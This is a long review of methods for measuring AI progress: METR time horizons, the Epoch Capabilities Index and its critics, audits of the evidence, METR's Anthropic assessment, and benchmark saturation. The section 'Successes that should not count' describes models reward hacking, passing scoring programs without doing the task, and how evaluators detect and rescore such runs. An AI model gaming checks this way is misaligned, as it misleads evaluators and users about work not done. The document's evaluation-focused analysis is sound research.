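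Results on very short tasks can change the estimated time horizon of a frontier model, as *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* shows (Alexander Barry, METR note, March 2026). The fitted curve gives a strong model a nearly perfect chance on a one-minute task, but real models occasionally fail such tasks. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered model was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

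This is a bad property for a measure of ability. Barry tried about ten other curves, including some that allow for a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Nearly all the results stayed within METR's published intervals, though those intervals are so wide that results were unlikely to fall outside them. Barry thinks the choice of tasks still adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

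Kwa had already warned against taking single figures literally, writing that Opus 4.5's horizon, published as 4 hours 49 minutes, could just as well be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. But Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

### Is each doubling equally hard?

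METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both multiply the horizon by ten, and they cover the same distance on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption by letting the data choose the relationship:

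P(success) = σ(α − β f(log₂ t))

Here α is the model's ability, and f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, that never decreases. Every model shares the same f and β. Making f a straight line would restore METR's assumption.

The spline was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours.

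To check whether the bend was specific to their sample, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted results on each group from a curve fitted to the other four. Their best estimates beat a straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures they tried. METR had also tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model and had too little data for that.

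Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline are nearly the same, so the finding matters more for 2023 and 2024 than for 2026. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, since their fits do not use release dates.

They also plotted ability (α) without converting it into hours. They found that, after rescaling, α matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's line may therefore track general ability on the suite better than it tracks human hours. If so, the trend would still hold, but its unit would be harder to interpret.

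The flat stretch suggests that difficulty may also not keep rising at the same rate past 30 hours, and a straight-line fit would not reveal a change. A jump from one day to one week could then be a small improvement, like the one from 3 minutes to 30, or a very large one. The November tasks are in this range.

The formula also leaves open why models fail more on longer tasks. One possibility is the accumulation of small errors that would explain much of the collapse on Apple's puzzles. If a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, the simplest curve is

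P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

With h = 120 minutes, the exponential curve gives 84% on a 30-minute task and 6% on an eight-hour one, where METR's curve gave 77% and 23%. The 80% horizon is 39 minutes instead of 24. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two curves on a public collection of mathematical programming problems. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper concludes that METR's method describes such data well but doesn't explain how models fail.

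### Errors in the human times

Everything so far treats t as known. But by Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in the January suite have an expert's estimate instead of a usable measurement. Measurements are much rarer for long tasks, and METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Barry estimated how large the errors were by comparing people who did the same task, and by checking researchers' estimates against measured times where METR had both. About 80% of single human attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and about 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose recorded times are too high, so a model that passes them looks better than it is.

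To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, Barry added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, but Barry would not rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

METR also leaves out the people who failed, an omission that works in the opposite direction. On the two suites with the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If the slow workers are the ones who run out of time or give up, the average time of the successful attempts is too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa's defence is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, in which case a failure after four hours doesn't show that the task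 takes more than four.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed 50% threshold with the human success rate, so that a model's horizon is the longest task on which it is more reliable than the people METR hired. On that measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The idea is attractive, but it gives a lot of weight to human failures that METR considers partly accidental. It is also fragile, because the success curves for models and humans both slope gently, and a small change in either moves the point where they cross a long way.

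ErnestScribbler's analysis, from November 29, 2026, is the most direct test of how much the uncertainty in the human times matters. Carrying that uncertainty through to the final results widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between workers would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

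The reason is simple. If METR's workers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice too long, and

log₂(2h) = log₂ h + 1

If every measured horizon were twice its true length, each point on the chart would sit one doubling too high, but the line through them would keep its slope. METR makes the same point in its main reply to its critics. Kwa says that the paper set out to estimate the slope, over tasks whose lengths span a factor of about 10,000, and that the slope is the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

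The reply fails if the error grows with the length of the task. In an invented example, the horizon rises from 2 minutes to 64 in 28 months, then to 512 in the next 12. It doubles five times in the first period, once every 5.6 months, and three times in the second, once every four months, so progress seems to have sped up. If the long tasks actually take half as long as METR thought, the last horizon should be 256 minutes. The second period then has only two doublings, one every six months, and progress no longer seems to have sped up. The doubling time over the whole 40 months changes much less, from 5 months to 5.7.

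Kwa concedes this point and credits it to a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham. Because most of the long tasks have estimated times, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest workers. If so, the times for those tasks would be too short, recent models would look weaker than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. Only METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

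### Successes that should not count

A scoring program can pass work that a person would reject. A model may find the expected answer on the machine, or write code that passes the checks without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to find suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. METR also removed or revised tasks for the January suite, in some cases because they were easy to cheat on.

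A few such decisions can change the horizon a lot when long tasks are scarce. Suppose a model passes 6 of 10 runs on eight-hour tasks, β is 0.6, and no other results constrain the curve. Its horizon is about 13 hours. Reviewers then find that three of the passes were illegitimate. If they score those runs as failures, the model has passed 3 of 10, and its horizon drops to about 3 hours. If they discard the runs instead, it has passed 3 of 7, and its horizon is about 6 hours. In a real suite, results on shorter tasks would also constrain the curve, so the differences would be smaller.

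How to score a run in which the model cheats depends on what the horizon is for. The model may have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure mixes its propensity to cheat into a measure of its capability. But someone deciding whether to give a model eight hours of work will still want the run counted as a failure, because the model didn't do the work.

Some suspicious successes appear to be genuine. About 15% of the January suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems with a human time of eight hours each. On four of them, the success rate rose from 0–50% with Opus 4.5 to 86–100% with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks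 the scores are legitimate and that Opus 4.6 is very good at problems where the aim is to make a program perform as well as possible. Even if he is right, 40% of the model's horizon would still depend on a handful of tasks.

### Building longer tasks

When a suite no longer has tasks hard enough for the newest models, longer tasks can be added, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Five people working on a 100-hour task would take 500 hours in total, about a fifth of all the human time in the original study, and some of them would probably fail.

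What counts as a very long task is also unclear. Cotra argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among four people, but a month-long project can have parts that different people build at the same time, and a year-long project nearly always does. If most such projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into clean pieces might itself be a two-month task.

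Cunningham has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need. A thousand one-hour problems would then count as about an hour, while a problem that a single mathematician must think through over a long period would keep its full length. No one has timed a suite of tasks this way, and hiring a team for each task would cost far more than hiring one person.

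## Can many benchmarks be joined into one scale of progress?

METR's method requires data on how long people take to do the tasks, which most benchmarks lack. Most benchmarks give only ordinary scores, and each covers a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older and much easier test. Researchers have to join such benchmarks to follow the frontier over several years.

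In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe a way to join many benchmarks into one scale. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers took part. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in.

### From scores to distances

The method gives each model one number and each benchmark two:

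score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's discrimination, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability rises.

This is the same logistic curve used in mental testing, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. C lies on a latent scale of ability, which researchers infer from many test results because they can't observe it directly.

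To get a distance out of two scores, one runs the formula backwards:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose two models score 73% and 95% on the same test. With α = 1, the first is 0.99 units above the test's difficulty and the second is 2.94 units above it, so they are 1.95 units apart. With α = 1.5, they are 1.30 units apart. Changing the value of α assumed for the test shrinks the gap by a third, even though the scores are the same.

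Researchers estimate α and D from models that took more than one test. This method, called linking, uses shared systems or shared questions to put results from different tests on a common scale. In an invented example, the models Ash and Birch take both an old test and a new one, while Cedar takes only the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 73% | 12% | 1 |
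| Birch | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Cedar | Not tested | 88% | 3 |

The scale needs a reference point, so we give the old test D = 0 and α = 1. Ash's 73% on that test then gives it C = 1, and Birch's 88% gives it C = 2. Birch scores 50% on the new test, so the new test has D = 2. Ash scores 12% on the new test, which means α(C − D) = −2. Ash's C is one unit below the test's D, so α = 2. Cedar's 88% on the new test means α(C − D) = 2, which puts Cedar one unit above the test's difficulty, at C = 3. The formula predicts that Cedar would have scored 95% on the old test.

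These estimates depend on the scores of Ash and Birch. If bad prompts or luck had given Ash 18% on the new test instead of 12%, the estimate of α would be 1.5 and Cedar would be at 3.3. The error in the older model's score would change Cedar's position even though Cedar's own score was the same.

Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent setup, and the rest came from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different models.

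The zero and the unit are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every C and D, or doubling every distance while halving every α, leaves every prediction unchanged. The paper fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

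### What one number leaves out

A single scale gives each model one number, whether it is good at coding and poor with images or the reverse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture capability, and say they chose it because it was the simplest thing to try. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula still explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Its errors can show where models are unusually strong or weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

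The index also agrees fairly well with METR's horizons. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and the fitted relationship was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Ho and colleagues found the frontier rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By this formula, that rise multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, or doubles it about every four months. So linear growth in Epoch's units and exponential growth in the horizon can describe the same progress. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie capability to anything outside them, but the trade-off is that its units are harder to interpret than hours.

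The newest and hardest benchmarks are the most difficult to place on the scale. When nearly every model scores close to zero, a large change in C or D hardly alters the predicted score, so the results give little evidence of how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for such tests are probably too high.

### The speed-up of 2024

By late 2025 Epoch AI had found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success.

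A later analysis by Epoch AI split the models by type. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the frontier advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. These are some of the scores, with 90% intervals where Epoch gives them:

| Model | Release | Index score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
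| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The frontier gained 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 12.5 in the ten months from GPT-5 to Fable 5. Both rates are just under 15 points a year, so up to June 2026 the public frontier had changed pace once and then risen steadily. GPT-6.2 Astra's reported score of 174 in November would be a gain of more than 11 points in about five months, nearly twice that rate. One model is weak evidence, though, and Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive, which also changes old scores. For example, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 144.2 to 145.9 between two editions.

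Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the acceleration in three other measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight curves to the earlier AI models' results on each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted later models' results, mainly up to six months ahead.

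Progress had sped up on the capabilities index, the horizons and the mathematics tests. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch would not commit to a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit its results best. Epoch suggests that WeirdML's rules, which allow five attempts at working code and no outside tools, differ from the conditions developers have trained for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of progress hard to detect. The other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, which are easier to train for, so Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to other kinds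 of work.

### Do equal points mean equal progress?

Progress in AI has accelerated if the frontier moved further in one year than in the year before. That comparison is meaningful only if a one-point gain at 125 represents as much progress as a one-point gain at 155. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has this property. The scales can show which of two models is better, but Lewis argues that the size of the gap is largely a product of the statistical model used to build the scale.

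The S-shaped curve determines the distances on the scale. Consider two gains of 22 percentage points on a test with α = 1, one from 50% to 72% and the other from 73% to 95%. The logistic curve makes the second gain about twice as large as the first, at 1.95 units against 0.94. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the two gains equal. The two models fit the data about equally well, with the logistic curve explaining about 86% of the variation in scores and the straight line about 87%.

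Lewis grants that swapping one reasonable curve for another changes the details more than the broad picture. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so it contains little information beyond their order that a different curve could distort. But a bend in a trend is one of those details. If every point below about 127, the frontier in April 2024, counted as 1.9 points, every model would keep its rank but the acceleration would disappear.

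One way to rule out such a stretched scale is to assume that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, differing only in position and steepness. Overlapping results then determine the distances on the scale. Lewis doubts that, on every benchmark anyone has built, a rise from 22% to 37% represents the same gain as one from 88% to 95%. Without the shared curve, the results give only an order, not distances.

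School testing has the same problem. Researchers who join tests for different ages into one scale find that the method affects whether children seem to learn faster or slower as they get older, even though the researchers often have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils. The Epoch index has only around 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

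The objection also applies to time horizons, even though they have real units. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people believe that, which is a good reason to plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, but that choice rests on intuition, not on the measurement.

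### New tests for new models

Lewis is more specifically suspicious of 2024, because reasoning models appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and many-step problems, which these models are good at. Using Epoch's code, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice as much if the fitting leaves out a term that shrinks the estimates.

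High discrimination makes a given difference in scores count for less in the formula, which is why 1.95 units became 1.30. It therefore doesn't inflate the index by itself, but underestimating it can. If a new test really has α = 1.5 and the fit estimates it as 1, a gap of 1.30 units appears as 1.95. Models improving at a steady pace would then seem to speed up by 50% as they moved from the old tests to the new one.

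A change in the mix of tests could also make progress appear to accelerate, even with perfect estimates for each test. Suppose models gain two units a year in mathematics and half a unit a year in writing. An index that weights them equally rises by 1.25 units a year. If mathematics then makes up 80% of the tests, the index rises by 1.7 units a year, which is 36% faster, even though models are improving no faster in either subject.

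Epoch presents METR's time horizons as independent support for the bend in its own scale, but Lewis thinks they may have the same fault. METR's suite combines several sets of tasks, and the easiest quarter are mostly software actions that take a person seconds. Progress on the suite appears to speed up at about the point where models move on from these to longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply, as one would expect when many steps must go right, steady improvement would produce a bend at that point.

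The size of the acceleration in METR's data depends on which version of the data is used and where it is split. In late 2025, Epoch estimated a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, which uses the January 2026 suite, shows horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, which makes the later trend slightly more than twice as steep on a logarithmic scale.

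Epoch's April report addresses some of the points in Lewis's essay, which came out four months later. Lewis points out that a lab could create an apparent burst of progress on a ranking by releasing many small upgrades. One of Epoch's four ways of preparing the data removes the effect of release frequency, and the results held up in all four. The mathematics index also helps, since a shift from general questions towards coding can't distort a scale made only of mathematics. However, the index's only test from before 2024 has 30% to 40% lower discrimination than the later ones, which makes the index less helpful than it looks.

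WeirdML is the one measure without a bend. This is awkward for Epoch, because a single test that stays the same should be free of Lewis's problem. But the line would also be straight if Epoch is right that nobody was training models for WeirdML's conditions. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that every task has the same discrimination, which is the point in dispute.

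Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The newer tests might distinguish between models better, and the formula might be accounting for this correctly. Older tests might also seem to distinguish poorly because most recent models score close to full marks on them. Refitting the index separately on older and newer benchmarks would be a more direct check, but Lewis did not do this because he considered the data already too thin.

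The two sides disagree less than they appear to. If developers concentrated on mathematics and programming, and the tests shifted to those subjects too, the speed-up there could be real even if it was wrong to call it a speed-up in "general capability". Epoch limits its own claim in much the same way. A speed-up in mathematics and programming during 2024 seems likely, but the 90% figure is much less certain.

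### How thin the links are

Costa audited the public evidence that forecasters rely on, as it stood on August 12, 2026. The audit covers 62 chosen systems, 27 closed and 35 with weights that anyone can download. It does not include every release, so its percentages describe only this sample.

Many forecasts assume that capability grows with the computing power used in training. Testing this with METR's time horizons requires systems with both a horizon and an estimate of training compute. In the sample, 43 systems have a compute estimate and 26 have a horizon, but only seven have both. Developers of closed models have largely stopped disclosing compute, and none of the closed releases from 2026 in the sample has an estimate. METR had measured none of the 35 open ones. A line through the seven systems would look smooth, but it couldn't separate the effect of training compute from that of better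 data, better algorithms or more computing at test time.

Costa also examined how METR's old suite of tasks relates to the January 2026 version, using seven models with horizons on both:

log₂(new horizon) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

With a slope of 1.206, each doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so the doubling time is about a sixth shorter. That is close to the drop from 109 days to 89 in METR's own trends for models from 2024 onwards. If the slope were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same amount and the doubling time would not change.

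The comparison uses only seven models, and the 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size would reliably detect a stretch only if it were about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 shared models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Deliberately choosing shared models that cover the whole range of ability could reduce that number.

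The audit also gives some support to Lewis. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Whether the new test stretches the scale depends on how the scores are expressed. The slope was 0.976 with the logarithm of the odds, which the Epoch formula uses, as if the new test were simply harder. It was 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with the logarithm of the score.

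Agreement between charts is also weaker evidence when they share a source. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. An error in METR's tasks or scoring would affect all 52, so they can't count as separate confirmations. Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and credits its open documentation with making the audit possible. Too few other organisations have done similar work for long enough to check METR's results.

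### A second speed-up at Anthropic

Other organisations have begun to build their own indexes. Kinniment and colleagues included one, which METR abbreviates to MCI, in the same November update as the new time-horizon tasks. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index. That version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of the company's model cards. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so a score on Anthropic's index isn't comparable with one on Epoch's.

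Anthropic's index is the main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

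METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as its average for March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It based those two numbers on judgement, and they are not a confidence interval. AP (2026) reported more loosely that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, whereas METR compared against the average for the whole period and covered only well-specified tasks.

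On Anthropic's index, growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The baseline period for this comparison begins at almost the same time as the faster period in Epoch's data, so this would be a second speed-up, separate from the one Epoch found.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower on the index than their capabilities warranted, in which case part of Anthropic's apparent speed-up would come from its later scores being more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

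The estimate also depends on which models are on the chart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that out. They make it less plausible, but a year is a short time to distinguish a jump from a faster pace. If the usual pace is 14 points a year, a one-off jump of 14 points on top of it and a doubled pace both leave the frontier 28 points higher at the end of the year. The two explanations predict very different scores only in the following year.

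METR based its conclusion on more than the index, but outsiders can see little of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it. Globaia reports that METR thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

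The judgment of an informed outside group with unusual access is still better evidence than a company's word. METR was also willing to publish the less dramatic 1.4 beside the 1.9. But the public evidence is a change in rate, measured over one year on an index that outsiders can't rebuild.

### Order, lags and rates

Lewis's objection matters least for the order of models. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are nearly 30 points apart, and no plausible curve or choice of tests would reverse their order. But the index can't rank Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5, because their scores are 162.5, 161.7 and 161.6, with intervals about six points wide. Even if it could, a buyer who mostly needs code, or mostly needs images, shouldn't use it to choose among them.

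Time lags are also a sound measure, because they depend only on the order of the scores and their dates. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 143.9 in December 2025, almost nine months after the frontier had passed that level. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 150.9 in April 2026, less than five months after the frontier got there. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change Z.ai's scores and the frontier's together, but not the lags. Allowing for the intervals around Z.ai's scores, the first lag was between eight and twelve months and the second between five and eight. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Z.ai was catching up on the tests in the index.

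A rate such as 14 points a year summarises how scores on the index have moved, and someone could use it to guess next year's score. It doesn't establish that models improved as much in 2026 as in 2025 in any sense beyond the tests.

A change in the rate of progress is the hardest claim to support, and more data of the same kind won't fully solve the problem. The frontier crosses each part of the scale only once, so comparing its speed in 2023 with its speed in 2026 means comparing gains near 125 with gains near 155, which were measured by different tests. The best evidence would come from tests that never change and cover a wide enough range of difficulty that models from before and after the suspected change all score well above zero and well below full marks. If the change appeared on many such tests, in subjects that developers had not singled out for training, it would be hard to attribute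 to the way the tests were joined.

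## How can a system be evaluated when it or the test changes during the work?

A fixed test is the best way to compare progress across years, but it stops being informative once the best systems can do almost all of it. The systems change too. A developer may replace a model while researchers are still studying it, and a better scaffold may later reveal abilities that no one had found in the model.

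### When a test runs out of hard questions

In 2026 Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found signs of saturation on nearly half, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of the multiple-choice test MMLU, which followed the usual pattern. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

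Score differences between models shrink near the top of a test. On the logistic curve, a gain in ability that raises one model from 50% to 62% would raise another from 95% to only 97%. Detecting the smaller difference takes six to seven times as many questions, even if no question is faulty.

Time horizons have no maximum, so a saturated suite produces very wide intervals instead of a cluster of high scores. Testers can estimate beforehand how much room a suite has left. In November 2025 METR built an imaginary agent by taking, for each task in its old suite, the results of whichever real agent had done best. The imaginary agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that looked faulty. No real agent was that good, because the method picks the luckiest one for every task, but it gave METR a rough idea of the longest horizon the suite could measure. METR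 introduced a larger suite at the end of January 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the new suite as nearly saturated.

### Harder questions and hidden ones

The usual response is to write harder questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use a simple model to explain why this gets expensive. In the notation of mental testing, with b for a question's difficulty and θ for the ability of frontier models, the model is

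usefulness of a question = φ(b − θ) × (1 − z)

The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability and falls on either side, because a question doesn't help rank models if they all get it right or all get it wrong. The number z, from 0 to 1, measures exposure, meaning how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their systems to it. A benchmark's value is the weighted sum over its questions.

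As θ rises, only a few experts can write useful questions. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, so the rising cost of upkeep is an assumption of their model, not a result. They support the assumption with data from micro1, a hiring platform, on the extra pay that such experts command. Harder questions also stay useful for only a limited time. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026, Lee notes, the best score was 44.7%.

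The other way to keep a question useful is to keep z low by hiding questions and replacing them regularly. Esposito and Zhang propose protected pools of live questions, run by an independent body, with public rules for how experts write and score the questions. They expect private benchmark makers to spend too little on this, because a maker pays the whole cost of a good test but captures only part of its value.

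If the questions are secret, outsiders can't find errors in them. Replacing questions also changes the test, so the maintainers have to link each new set to the last one. They can't yet rely on models to write the new questions. Newsroom America reports that when Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

### Learning from correct answers

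A transcript, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, may reveal differences that a perfect score hides. Similarly, two accountants can both file a correct return even if one tried three wrong forms first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, from the research programme LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this idea on models whose abilities the researchers could check.

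The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and tried to predict the abilities of eight new models from seven or eight released in the previous half-year. They counted a question as saturated if the three strongest earlier models all answered it correctly. The prediction methods saw only correct solutions to saturated questions, so they could not infer ability from scores. The researchers used the remaining, harder questions to estimate each new model's real ability on a latent scale, and compared the predictions with these estimates.

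In the most successful method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts for signs of which solver was more capable. The method then used the known abilities of the earlier models to convert these comparisons into a position on the scale. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better).

| Subject | Guessing the earlier models' average | Comparing transcripts in pairs |
|---|---|---|
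| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Overall, the error fell by a factor of about five, but the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Scoring each transcript by itself, or feeding its length and style into a formula, did not reliably beat the guess.

The guess is a weak baseline because it assumes that new models are no better than those from the last half-year, which nobody following the field would expect. A forecaster who added the usual half-year's gain would probably have done better than the left-hand column, so the factor of five overstates how much the transcripts add to what people already know.

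Another limit is access to the models' reasoning, which developers of closed models usually hide. Without it, the error in coding, cybersecurity and science was three to four times as large. Even so, in coding the judge beat the guess without seeing the reasoning on all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The method failed badly when reasoning models arrived in early 2025. In mathematics, its average squared error was 0.24 for three new models of the older type and 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which it rated far too low. Deleting the long reasoning from the transcripts only halved the error. In four of the ten half-year periods the researchers tried across mathematics and science, the method did no better than the guess. Comparing transcripts is an easy way to pick out models that deserve a harder test, but a low estimate should not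 reassure anyone, because the method is least accurate when a new kind of model appears.

### Systems that change before the results are in

The system being tested can change even during a two-week study. METR received an early checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR to treat the later one as final. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR reran them and sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14.

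Studies of people using AI tools take months, which gives the tools much longer to change. METR (2026) describes how this undermined one of the best-known trials of AI assistance. From February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

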